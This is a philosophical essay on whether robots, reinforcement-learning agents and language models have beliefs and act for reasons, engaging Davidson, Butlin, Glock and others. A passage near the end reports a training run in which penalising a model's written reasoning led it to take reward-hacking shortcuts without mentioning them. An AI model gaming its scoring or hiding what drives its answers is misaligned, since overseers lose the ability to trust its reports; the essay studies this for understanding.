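Instead of negated sentences, we can use situations that separate things that normally occur together. If we find a state in the delivery robot that seems to mean "blocked", we should check it with the trolley beside a clear corridor and with a blocked corridor but no trolley. A probe that actually detects the trolley will fail these tests, much as Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed with "cannot". We can test coherence further by checking that the probabilities of "open" and "closed" add up to 1, and that the robot makes the same prediction about the corridor whether it approaches from the lift or the stairs.

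Uniformity would mean that the agent encodes "blocked" the same way for every corridor. The Sokoban network comes close, since the same channel stands for a push to the right wherever the box is. Use is easier to test in a robot than in a language model, because engineers know the robot's goals. If they switch its internal state from "open" to "closed", the charging robot should go right to charge, but it should still go left if its task is to inspect closed doors. In a Dreamer agent, the summary of the present situation might pass this test, while the part that predicts the results of actions might fail it, because the agent doesn't use that part when choosing what to do.

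A robot can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. A thermostat is accurate, and its state controls the furnace, but it fails the part of coherence that requires combinations of contents. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the better a representation does, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like, but they don't set a pass mark. They also chose the criteria partly to suit their own purposes. They included uniformity, for example, because researchers could hardly use a representation that they had to decode afresh for every topic.

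### Doing without a definition

If no list of conditions fits all the cases, we can start from the clear ones. Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, takes human beings as the paradigm, since it can't turn out that no human has ever believed anything. For everything else, we ask how similar it is to humans and in what respects. Keil thinks our words for mental states are made for adult humans, so we are unsure what to say about infants, animals and robots. The differences can still be real, just as some people are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins.

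The delivery robot resembles us in predicting what will happen, correcting its estimates and choosing a route accordingly. It differs in having no language, few interests and no biological needs. Keil's approach explains well why we hesitate over the robot, but not which similarities matter. As he says himself, everything is similar to everything else in endless ways.

Schwitzgebel's account is more specific because it lists the dispositions that belong to each belief, and people can have some without the others. Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he does smoke it. According to Schwitzgebel, once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she *really* believes. He also describes *modularized* believing, in which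 someone fits the pattern in only one area of practical skill. A driver may know exactly when to turn into her driveway without being able to put it into words. The delivery robot is much like her, except that everything it does falls within one area of practical skill.

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) rejects this account and contrasts it with "deep" accounts, on which having a belief depends on whatever causes the dispositions. The table robot has all the same behavioural dispositions as the robot with a world model. If neither robot has experiences, Schwitzgebel could distinguish them only by their *cognitive* dispositions, such as a tendency to draw conclusions. A defender of a deep account could instead distinguish them by the state that stands for the blocked corridor, which only the robot with a world model has.

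To say that the robot believes to some degree that the corridor is blocked is to describe how much its state is like a belief, which is different from how confident the robot is. It might give a blockage a probability of 0.99 in a state that affects only one turn, or a probability of 0.7 in a state that it uses for every task. The second state is more like a belief, even though the robot is less confident. Schwitzgebel makes the same distinction for Geraldine, who is confident of different things about her son at different times rather than 60% sure. Putting all the features of belief on a single scale also requires us to decide how much each one counts. If one robot's predictions are very accurate but isolated and another's are less accurate but well integrated, we can't tell from the idea of degrees which robot is closer to having beliefs.

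There may be several kinds of belief, or several belief-like states that share one name. Tamar Gendler introduced the term *alief* for automatic responses that can conflict with what someone believes, as when a person trembles on a glass walkway they know is safe. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, point out that such proposals still assume that our unconscious states have roughly the structure of conscious judgements, and they question that assumption. Jack Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that the states behind our words and those behind our other behaviour both meet the usual tests imperfectly, so both are equally good candidates for belief.

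On this approach, we could say that the delivery robot fully has a practical kind of belief and lacks the kind people express in assertions. This is clearer than saying that it partly believes something, and it would also suit many animals. But we risk inventing a new kind of belief for every difficult case. A separate kind is worth having only if its members share more than the feature we used to pick them out.

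Finally, we can choose a definition to suit our purpose. An engineer trying to find out why the robot keeps taking the long way round may do well to say that it believes the corridor is blocked, because this directs attention to its model rather than its motors. Someone deciding whether to trust the robot's reports about the corridor needs to know whether they reflect the state that guides its movements. Schwitzgebel accepts this flexibility, and compares asking what belief really is to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game.

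Stich would resist going that far. He thinks that if beliefs and subdoxastic states play different roles in the mind, psychologists need a way to distinguish them, whatever words they use. There is also a danger that people will choose the definition that gives them the answer they want. A company could use McCarthy's criteria to advertise robots with beliefs, and a competitor could use Davidson's to deny that any robot has them. But a purpose only settles which features to look for. How the delivery robot works determines whether it has one state that tracks the corridor, survives the test with the trolley and guides both deliveries and inspections.

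## When a choice made with a world model is made for a reason

Even if the delivery robot meets an agreed definition of belief, we can't conclude that it turns right for the reason that the left corridor is blocked, because an agent can have a belief while something else causes its action. On Davidson's account, which is the best known, an agent acts for a reason when a belief and a desire make the action sensible and also cause it in the right way.

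### A belief and a desire as causes

Suppose someone flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it. Davidson called this pair of desire and belief a *primary reason*. He counted as a desire any favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, from an urge to a sense of duty, and the belief is that the particular action is of that kind. According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, Davidson's two main claims are that a primary reason always consists of such a pair and that it causes the action.

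The second claim was controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that desires and actions have a logical connection, which rules out a causal one. They argued that we can't say what the desire to light the room is without mentioning lighting the room. Few people accept this argument now, largely because of Davidson's reply.

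Davidson's own argument was that only a difference in what caused an action can distinguish the reason someone acted on from the other reasons they had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that people often have many reasons for doing something but act on only one of them. Suppose Marta flies to Lisbon, where her brother lives, and the trip also gets her out of painting her fence. Both considerations make the trip sensible. If she went only to see her brother, then avoiding the fence was a reason for her to go but not the reason she went.

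His account can be combined with the common view that a motivating reason is a consideration, such as that the left corridor is blocked, and not a state of mind. We can hold both by saying that the robot's belief causes it to turn and that its reason for turning is the thing it believes.

### Deviant causal chains

The words "in the right way" turned out to be the hardest part of the account. In an example of Davidson's, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire make loosening his grip sensible, and they cause it, but he isn't acting for a reason, or really acting at all.

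In another example, a man drives to his uncle's house to kill him for the inheritance. On the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He had a reason to drive there and acted on it, but the killing was an accident, although he wanted it and his plan led to it. Philosophers call both kinds of case *deviant causal chains*.

Suppose, similarly, that when the charging robot predicts a large reward in the left passage, its search runs longer, and the extra computing draws so much power that its left wheel slows down. The robot veers left before the search has finished. Its prediction and the worth of the charger have caused this movement and also make it sensible, but the robot has not yet chosen anything.

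One way to exclude this case is to ask what would have happened if the search had favoured the right passage. The wheel would still have slowed down, so the movement didn't depend on the search result. When the robot works normally, a different result leads to a different turn. This test is good but incomplete. An engineer might watch the search results on a screen and steer the robot to match them by remote control. The movement would then depend on the results, but the engineer would be steering the robot.

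Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right way of causing an action is, and suggested treating his account as giving only necessary conditions. Alvin Goldman, another defender of causal theories, thought that finding the right way was a task for science. Robots give Goldman's view some support. Engineers know how a search result should reach the wheels because they built the robot, and they can check whether a particular result got there that way. We can see that the robot normally differs from the climber without a definition that covers every possible agent.

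Nobody designed how a trained network gets from its world model to a choice, so researchers have to find out. The Sokoban experiments provide some evidence. When researchers changed the planned route in the network's activity, the agent usually took the new route, as we would expect if its plans guide its moves because of what they represent.

### Finding belief and desire in a search

The charging robot at the fork predicts a 0.9 chance of reaching the fast charger if it goes left. The charger is worth 10 points, so going left is worth 9, while going right is worth 6. If Davidson's account applies, the prediction is the belief, the worth of the charger is the desire, and comparing 9 with 6 is the practical reasoning that leads from the belief and desire to the action.

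The prediction at least has the right kind of content, because it concerns what would happen *if the robot went left*. Someone needs a belief of that kind to go left for the sake of the charger. A forecast of where the robot will probably end up wouldn't be enough. The prediction is only 90% certain, but that isn't a problem, since people carry umbrellas when there is a moderate chance of rain.

Davidson would have rejected this match because he thought that belief requires language. To apply his account to robots, we have to accept his theory of action without his theory of belief. This seems possible, because his theory of action requires states that represent how to get something and that cause behaviour accordingly, and a theory such as Dretske's or Millikan's could explain how such states represent anything without language.

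The robot's desire is harder to identify. The obvious candidate is reward. Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes reward as the "intrinsic desirability" of a state and contrasts it with expected value. If only drinking coffee is rewarding, grinding the beans has no reward of its own but has high expected value because it leads to the coffee. This resembles the difference between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means.

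However, the reward signal arrives only after the robot has acted, so it can't be the desire that made the robot act. It is more like the taste of the coffee than the desire for it. If engineers stopped the robot from learning and switched off the signal, the robot would go on choosing as before. It would still have its reward model, which gives the fast charger 10 points.

The reward model would be an odd desire, because it has the direction of fit of a belief, meaning that it is supposed to match the world. If the fast charger turned out to yield 4 points, the model's prediction of 10 would be mistaken. Perhaps the reward model is a belief that the fast charger gives 10 points, and the robot desires only points. But the robot may contain nothing that represents getting points as a goal, only a search that picks the option with the highest total. Its desire would then consist in how the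 search works rather than in a separate state.

Alternatively, we can count the 10 points as a desire for the charger, because they combine with any prediction about how to reach the charger and make the robot favour whatever leads there. Experience can correct the number, but that doesn't rule out this reading, since people also stop wanting a dish when they find that it tastes bad. Both readings give the robot something that works like a desire, but on this one its reason for going left is that the charger is there, and on the other its reason is that going left will earn more points.

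Some people will object that the robot's desires aren't its own, since an engineer chose the rewards. No one chooses an animal's rewards for it. Haas quotes Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward: the taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the animal itself has to give it a value. Robots and animals do differ in this way, but people also owe many desires to their upbringing, and they act on these as much as on any others. The engineer's choice of rewards also doesn't determine what the trained agent will pursue. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which traits training makes more common and why, and these could include a tendency to seek reward for its own sake.

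The value that a model-free robot learns for going left fits Davidson's notion of desire less well. It both describes going left and guides the robot's choice, so the robot has no separate desire to combine with a new belief.

The last match, between comparing totals and practical reasoning, has some direct support. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that planning is simulating outcomes with a model of the environment, and that this simulation is a form of deliberation. Its evidence includes two-stage tasks, in which people's first choice affects which options they will probably get in the second stage. People's first choices often reflect both these probabilities and the value of the later options, as one would expect if they simulated what would follow.

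The abstract argues against Michael Bratman, an influential philosopher of planning. He holds that people first form an intention, which ends their deliberation about what to pursue, and then work out the means. In a forward search, the agent evaluates means and ends together. The charging robot compares two complete options, each with a route and an outcome, rather than first choosing the fast charger and then looking for a way there. People may not plan a holiday this way, but reasoning about what to do doesn't have to follow Bratman's order to count as reasoning.

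A search can also show which reason the robot acted on. Suppose the robot gets 1 extra point for passing a mail tray just inside the left passage, so left is now worth 10 and right is still worth 6. Without the tray, the robot would still go left, since left would be worth 9. Without the charger, it would go right. The tray was a reason to go left, but the charger made the difference. If the tray were worth 7 points, either would have been enough on its own, and there would be no single reason for which the robot went left. The same can be true of people, so there may be no single reason for which Marta flew to Lisbon.

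### Outcome devaluation

Researchers can't look up an animal's reward model, but they can change how much the animal values an outcome and see whether its behaviour changes. This method is called *outcome devaluation*. Daw describes the standard case in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*. A rat learns to press a lever for food such as cheese. It might press because it wants cheese and knows that pressing produces it. Or training might have given it a habit, so that the sight of the lever triggers a press without any thought of cheese.

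Experimenters can test whether a rat presses a lever to get food or out of habit by making the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and then returning the rat to the lever. They withhold the food during this test so that the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on. In experiments, rats often do press less, but rats that have had a great deal of training may keep pressing for food they don't want.

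Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson built a philosophical test on this method in 1990 and defended it against Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argue that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it leads to a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also interact rationally. This is close to Davidson's account, but it can be tested on rats.

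One of their examples is an experiment that Dickinson ran with G. R. Dawson. Hungry rats learned to get a sugar solution by their own actions, and the experimenters then made them thirsty instead. Thirst changed a rat's behaviour only if the rat had already consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who skipped this step, expecting thirst alone to change how much the rats wanted a sweet drink, might have wrongly concluded that they weren't acting on beliefs and desires at all.

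A planner that had to learn rewards from experience would behave in the same way. Thirst doesn't change what the rat's action produces, so the prediction is still correct. But until the rat has tried the solution while thirsty, its estimate of the solution's value dates from when it was hungry. Like a prediction, the rat's desire for the solution seems to need correction by experience. This is an answer to the worry that a reward model is too much like a prediction to be a desire.

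Heyes and Dickinson contrast this with a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food, and pecked at the light. The experimenters then made each peck cancel the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got no food, so the light stopped signalling food and the pecking died out. The food then came back, and the pigeon began to peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

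Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal in such an experiment might still believe that its approach brought food, because food sometimes came. This is unlikely for the pigeon, because it resumed pecking after receiving food for *not* pecking, which should have weakened any belief that pecking brought food.

This test can miss real cases, as with the rats that had not tasted the solution. Allen and Bekoff also objected that a belief might cause behaviour that isn't a rational means to anything. Heyes and Dickinson accept this but ask how anyone could distinguish such behaviour from behaviour that no belief had caused. Their question is fair for pigeons, whose beliefs we can investigate only through what they do, but it has less force for robots, whose internal states we can examine.

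### Devaluing the robot's charger

The same experiment works on robots. Suppose engineers lower the fast charger's value from 10 points to 4 in a workshop, let the robot use it there until it has learned the new value, and then put the robot back. A robot that searches with its world model now calculates that going left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points. Going right is still worth 6, so the robot switches at once.

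A simple model-free robot has a stored value of 9 for going left and 6 for going right, and nothing it learned in the workshop changes either number. It goes left as before. After each trip, it corrects the stored value by a fraction of the error, called the *learning rate*. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the trip ends at the charger or the closed door, the rule is

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

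The reward on any one trip is 4 or 0, with an average of 3.6. An average trip therefore lowers the value from 9 to 8.46, and the next one to about 7.97. After *n* average trips, the value is

3.6 + 5.4 × 0.9ⁿ

This is about 6.18 after seven trips and 5.92 after eight, so the robot starts to prefer the right passage only after eight trips. If it found the door open every time, it would need nine.

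According to Daw, a model-free agent stores only a summary, either of total value or of which action to prefer, and a summary contains nothing to adjust when a goal changes.

The speed of the switch isn't conclusive evidence, though. Suppose a model-free robot had trained in a building where the charger's worth changed every day and a display at the fork showed the current figure. It would learn to go left when the display showed 10 and right when it showed 4, so it could switch at once without predicting anything. Heyes and Dickinson recommend testing animals in situations unlike those they are adapted to, because a habit can look rational in familiar ones. For the same reason, the engineers' trip to the workshop is a better test if the robot has never encountered a change in the charger's worth.

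An agent can also fail the test even though it searches. MuZero adapted only partly when van Seijen and colleagues lowered one reward. An agent might predict the old reward by mistake or fail to look far enough ahead, and still choose for the sake of the outcome it predicted. Someone who hasn't heard that a café has closed can still walk there to get good coffee.

### Minimal agency

The model-free robot can act for a reason only if it can act at all. Butlin has proposed an account of *minimal agency*, the most basic difference between things that act and things that don't. It starts from his objection that AlexNet, the image classifier, would qualify as an agent under Dretske's conditions.

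When engineers train a classifier, they give it the correct label after each image, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learning agent receives only a score, and what it does affects the situation it faces afterwards. To do well, it has to learn to reach situations in which it can earn more later. Butlin calls outputs *instrumental* if the system produces them because they contribute to good performance over a whole series of interactions. He proposes that something is an agent if and only if

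- it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning, and
- this process is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it and that its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback over episodes of interaction.

Model-free agents can meet both conditions. In *Q-learning*, a common model-free method, the agent learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. It corrects each value in proportion to the error

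*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount factor and *a′* is the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, *s′*. Suppose a robot has to press a button, which earns nothing, before it can open a door that leads to a charger. Once the robot has learned that opening the door is valuable, the error for pressing the button becomes positive, so the value of pressing rises too. In this way, credit for the charger passes back to earlier actions. The charging robot's simpler rule is a special case, in which no later value remains to be added.

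AlexNet fails the second condition because its answers don't change its inputs. A system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best also fails it if its choices don't change the situation. Butlin also excludes language models trained only to predict text. But he suggests that a chatbot could act if it predicted how a user would respond, evaluated the conversations that might follow, and chose what to write accordingly.

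If engineers freeze a robot's weights, it remains an agent on this account, because its past learning still explains its behaviour. But a second robot trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's choices would not be an agent, however closely it matched them. Butlin accepts this because he thinks an agent's history determines its goals, and so what counts as success for it. He adds that if we looked only at how a system reasons at the moment of choice, we couldn't distinguish AlexNet, an image classifier, from DQN, a model-free program that plays Atari games, since neither reasons much.

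This verdict on the copy will seem wrong to people who think that two robots with identical workings must either both be agents or both not be agents. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) avoid drawing a line between agents and non-agents by describing agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, including representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and learning. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room ranks low on this profile, but they see little reason to deny that it is an agent of some sort. Their approach makes systems easier to compare, but it doesn't specify which of these capacities an agent needs to act for a reason.

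Butlin's account faces a further problem with planners that did not learn their models. If engineers typed the numbers 0.9 and 10 into a planner by hand, it would search exactly as the charging robot does and go left. Butlin says that such a planner isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing. Yet by Davidson's conditions, it seems to choose for the same reason as the charging robot. The accounts differ here because Davidson considers what causes the action now, and Butlin considers how the system came to act as it does. A robot that has learned its model and searches with it satisfies both.

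### The case for forward search

Minimal agency doesn't imply acting for reasons. Butlin points out that having goals in his sense doesn't make an agent's behaviour goal-directed rather than habitual, so an agent could have them and still act from habit, like the overtrained rat. In his 2023 paper, he further proposes that reinforcement learning agents that use a model for forward search can act for reasons.

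There is a good case that the charging robot goes left for a reason. Its prediction about going left and its estimate of what the charger is worth together cause the turn and make it sensible. A change in either can also change the robot's choice in the appropriate direction. If the robot learned that the door was open only half the time, going left would be worth 5 and it would go right, just as it does when the charger loses its value. The comparison between left and right also controls the wheels in the way it is supposed to. The robot therefore meets Davidson's conditions if its predictions are beliefs and its estimates of worth are desires.

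The remaining doubts are mostly about those two assumptions and about whether acting for a reason also requires understanding it as a reason. Someone who denies that the robot has beliefs can say that it does something *like* acting for a reason, as Stich might say of inferences in the visual system. This doubt would be about the robot's states, so improving its search would not remove it.

### Can a model-free agent have intent?

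Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent needs neither a model nor a search to act intentionally. They draw on the popular division of human thinking into *System 1*, fast and intuitive, and *System 2*, slow and deliberate. A model-free agent looks up what to do, much as an expert recognises a familiar situation and responds to it. They warn that psychologists disagree about whether the division is sound, but their argument doesn't depend heavily on the division.

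The best support for their view is that people do many things intentionally without deliberating. An experienced driver changes gear out of habit, but it would be strange to say she does so unintentionally. Criminal law makes similar distinctions. People who act while asleep may escape liability because they weren't aware of what they were doing. Someone who kills after a sudden provocation may have a partial excuse, but the law still treats the killing as wrong, although it involved little deliberation.

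Davidson agreed that acting for a reason doesn't require reasoning beforehand. In one of his examples, a cook adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste. She acts for a reason even if she didn't think about it at the time, as long as, had she been aware of her attitudes, she would have reasoned from them that adding the spice was the thing to do.

This example supports Ashton and Franklin's argument less than it seems to. The cook has a belief about what the spice does to the stew and a desire for a better stew, whether or not she thinks about them. If her guests preferred bland food, she could use the same belief to leave the spice out. The driver likewise knows what changing gear does. The model-free charging robot has only a value of 9 for going left. It has nothing it could have used to reason its way to going left, so its lack of reasoning differs from the cook's.

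Under R. A. Duff's legal definition, which Ashton and Franklin mention, someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The model-free robot doesn't clearly meet this definition either. We might count its 9 as a belief that going left brings reward, and say that it intends to get reward. But it has no state that represents reaching the charger, so under Duff's definition it can't intend to reach it.

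It may still make sense to say that a model-free robot turns left *in order to* charge, because training reinforced this turn for its results. Butlin's account explains that use of the phrase well. But the reason explains why the robot is disposed to turn left, whereas if the robot had chosen the turn by searching with a model, the reason would explain that particular turn. The argument also applies only to agents that really lack a model. The Sokoban network was trained with a model-free method, but it predicts where boxes will go and chooses between routes, so it is a better candidate for acting on reasons than one would expect from the term "model-free".

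### Choices settled in training

Dreamer agents, which practise in a world model but don't look ahead when they act, fall between these cases. Suppose a charging robot of this type learns in the workshop that the fast charger is worth 4. It keeps turning left until further training changes its actor, even though its model implies that left is worth 3.6 and right is worth 6.

If the model's states were beliefs and desires, this robot would be acting against them, like someone who drives to their old office on the first morning of a new job. That person knows where the new office is but isn't acting on that knowledge. Davidson's account correctly implies that the robot has a reason to go right and that it isn't going left for any reason its model now provides.

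Now suppose the robot trains for another night before it returns to the fork. It imagines many left turns, each worth 3.6 on average, and the actor comes to prefer the right. In the morning the robot goes right, though it hasn't driven left since the charger's worth changed. A model-free robot could not have done this. The charger's new worth caused the robot to switch, through predictions about going left. But the robot no longer needs those predictions when it reaches the fork, so it would still go right if engineers deleted the part of the model that makes them.

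A person can act for a reason they considered long before. If Marta decided last year to always take the train to work because parking is expensive, she takes it today for that reason without thinking about parking. She still believes that parking is expensive, and if she learned that it had become free, she could reconsider on the spot. If she had forgotten why she takes the train, we would call it a habit that once had a reason. Even if a reason shaped the Dreamer robot's choice during the night, the robot is closer to this second case, because whatever its model may still imply about the charger does not affect its choice at the fork.

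An agent that usually searches before choosing can also choose without searching, as MuZero does when engineers limit it to a single simulation. Even when MuZero does search, it may only confirm the move it would have made anyway. To find out whether the move depended on the search, we could change something that only the search takes into account and see whether the move changes. More search made little difference to a trained MuZero's scores in Atari games, so the move may often stay the same.

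### Stated reasons and operative reasons

We usually learn people's reasons by asking them. But in 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people seemed to give reasons that could not have been the ones they had acted on. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often interpret their own behaviour, much as an observer would, instead of looking directly at its causes. The experiments suggest that people can be sincere and still wrong about why they acted. However, the experiments had serious methodological problems, and they don't show that people never know their reasons, since an interpretation can be correct.

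Language models can give reasons too, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that bears on how far we can trust this text as a record of why a model gave its answer. In one training run, a penalty for *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

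The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

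If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. So the penalty would have made the model somewhat less likely to mention a shortcut without reducing the number it took.

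Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the written reasoning caused the decline in the first run. That was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere, and Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

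Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it helps describe what went wrong. In a silent case, the written reasoning might include a good reason for a solution, such as that it passes all the tests, when the model chose the solution because it exploited a flaw in the scoring. The text would leave out what led the model to choose it, whether the model has beliefs and desires or only states that resemble them.

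Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. The model's reasoning is part of the input from which it produces its answer, so what it writes can influence what it does. A robot's log for the maintenance staff may have no such influence. To check whether a written reason influenced the answer, researchers could change the reason and see whether the answer changes. If a model wrote that it had chosen a train because it was the cheapest, they could change the fares so that another train was cheaper. If the model then kept its choice but wrote that the train was the most comfortable, we would have grounds to doubt both explanations.

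## Whether acting for a reason requires understanding it as one

When the charging robot compares the two passages and turns left, it doesn't consider whether the charger is a good reason to turn left. A person on the way to a café, by contrast, can stop and ask whether cheap coffee justifies a twenty-minute walk. Many philosophers think that a being that can't ask such questions never acts for reasons, even if something like a belief and a desire causes its behaviour in the way Davidson described.

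### The demanding view

In *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, Alvarez (2016) describes a motivating reason as one that the agent takes to favour the action. In one example, Ada goes into college on a Saturday because there is an important lecture. She can do this without thinking about her own mind, but she has to take the lecture to count in favour of going. This requirement seems to exclude animals and robots.

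Niederl and Virányi (2026) spell out the requirement in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*. An agent responds to a fact as a reason if it recognises that the fact favours doing something and does it, or tries to, because of this. They attribute a similar view to Christine Korsgaard and quote a later paper in which Alvarez asks for "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", that is, thinking about what one ought to do or what is valuable. For example, a fire in a building is a reason to leave. A mouse that runs from the smoke does what this reason favours, but on the demanding view it acts *for* the reason only if it somehow grasps that the fire favours leaving.

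As Kohler (2021) explains, Korsgaard thinks that animals can form new connections through learning and choose between hiding places, and that a conception they form of the world guides their movements. Human beings can also weigh reasons and choose among them. Plants and artefacts have parts that serve purposes, but they have no conception of the world to guide them. A robot with a world model fits this scheme badly, because it is an artefact that learns and uses a representation of its surroundings to decide where to go. By these criteria it is more like an animal than a plant, though it would still lack the ability to weigh reasons, which Korsgaard thinks is special to people.

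Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, reconstructs the case against animals roughly like this:

1. To act in the light of reasons, an agent must be able to reflect on them.
2. To reflect on a reason, it must think of it as a reason and not merely as a fact.
3. To think of something as a reason, it must have the concept of a reason.
4. Only a being with language can have this concept.
5. Non-human animals have no language.
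6. So non-human animals can't act in the light of reasons.

The argument starts from the idea that someone who could never weigh one consideration against another, or set one aside, would hardly be treating either as a reason for acting. Weighing a fact as a reason takes more than thinking about it. One of Ada's classmates might know that there is a lecture on Saturday without it occurring to him that this is a reason to go in. The argument brings in language because the concept of a reason is abstract, and the clearest sign that children are beginning to grasp it is that they answer "why?" with "because".

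The charging robot has no language either, so the argument applies to it as much as to a dog. The argument doesn't apply to language models, which routinely answer "why?" questions. Those answers don't show that the models act for reasons, because the argument gives only necessary conditions, and Google's training run showed that a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning. But anyone who excludes language models on these grounds has to argue separately that they lack the concepts their words normally express.

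The answer depends largely on how much recognising a reason involves. Niederl and Virányi cite Paul Boghossian's admission that hardly any adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring when responding to reasons. They therefore adopt a modest reading, on which an agent recognises that a fact favours an action if, given the facts, the agent is competently drawn towards that action. The charging robot comes close to meeting this requirement. Its preference for the left passage gets stronger or weaker with how often the door is open and how much the charger is worth, which are the facts that make going left a good or bad idea. Planners may therefore satisfy a requirement this modest, while a much stricter one starts to exclude people who act without stopping to think.

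### Glock's distinction and Keil's reply

Hans-Johann Glock rejects the argument's starting point. *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (Glock, 2019) distinguishes the ability to act for reasons from the capacity to reflect on them, and claims that some animals can act for reasons without being able to reflect on them. According to Niederl, Glock holds that an animal can act if it can respond to the same stimulus in different ways and if what it takes to be the case is separate from what it wants. A dog can learn not to attack strangers, and a pig will look for a puddle of mud only if it wants to bathe. Such animals pursue goals in light of the facts around them. For Glock, reasons are facts, so an animal that is aware of the rain is aware of a reason to take shelter, whether or not it thinks of the rain as a reason.

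The charging robot passes these two tests. It can turn either way at the same fork, and it separately predicts where a passage leads and estimates the value of the charger there. The model-free robot fails because its single score for turning left combines the prediction and the estimate. Glock also requires the goals to be the animal's own, which is harder to establish for a robot.

His main argument against the demanding view is that nobody could develop the capacity to reflect on their reasons if they had no reasons to begin with. This is true, but it doesn't quite prove his point, since a being can have a reason without acting for it. Ben had a reason to go home when his babysitter fell ill, though he knew nothing about it. Children might have reasons of this kind for years and then learn to reflect on reasons and to act for them at the same time, but the way toddlers behave makes this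 hard to believe. A toddler who drags a chair over to a shelf seems to do it because the biscuits are up there, long before she could discuss whether that is a good reason.

According to Pfisterer, Rathgeb and Schmidt in *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, Alvarez replies to Glock that we can explain the behaviour he describes without supposing that animals are aware *that* things are a certain way. She also argues that the abilities he ascribes to them are more complex than he thinks. A dog might react to the rain without being aware that it is raining. This is hard to test in dogs, but researchers can look inside a robot. If the delivery robot reacts only to a yellow patch in its camera image, Alvarez's explanation is correct. If it has a state that stands for the blocked corridor and uses that state on both deliveries and inspections, her explanation is incomplete.

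Keil objects to Glock's account on different grounds. A fact can't move someone who is unaware of it, so Glock says that animals act in the light of facts *as they see them*. Keil thinks this addition leaves little difference between Glock's account and Davidson's. He also holds that a fact becomes a reason only when someone adopts it as one, and that we understand this by looking at how people give reasons and accept or dispute them. Animals, he argues, take no part in this and can't represent anything they believe as speaking for or against an action. We can see that the rain makes it sensible for the dog to go indoors, but, as Keil puts it, "The light being shed is in the eye of the beholder." He considers it a misuse of words to say that the dog acts for a reason. He points out that Glock himself once wrote that what matters is the ability to justify one's beliefs and actions, which no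 animal has.

Keil is right that behaving in a way others can find sensible differs greatly from making up one's mind about what speaks for an action. But the ability to justify an action often plays no part in producing it. Suppose a driver brakes because a child has run into the road. If asked afterwards, she would mention the child, but she would have braked for the same reason if nobody had asked, or if a blow to the head had left her unable to answer. Keil could reply that she still belongs to a kind of being that gives reasons, unlike a dog that stops short at the kerb. This is true, but it doesn't identify what the dog lacked when it stopped.

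By Keil's standard, a chatbot that produces fluent justifications would, oddly, seem to do better than a robot that compares its options but can't talk. To avoid this result, we would have to add that the reasons an agent gives must be connected to what it does. Suppose the charging robot could report what its search had compared, and somebody told it that it was only going to the next room and didn't need a fast charge. If it then revised its estimate of the fast charger and went right, it would be taking part in the practice in a way that mattered to its choices. Keil's argument doesn't show that a machine couldn't do this.

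### Reasons that work only in some contexts

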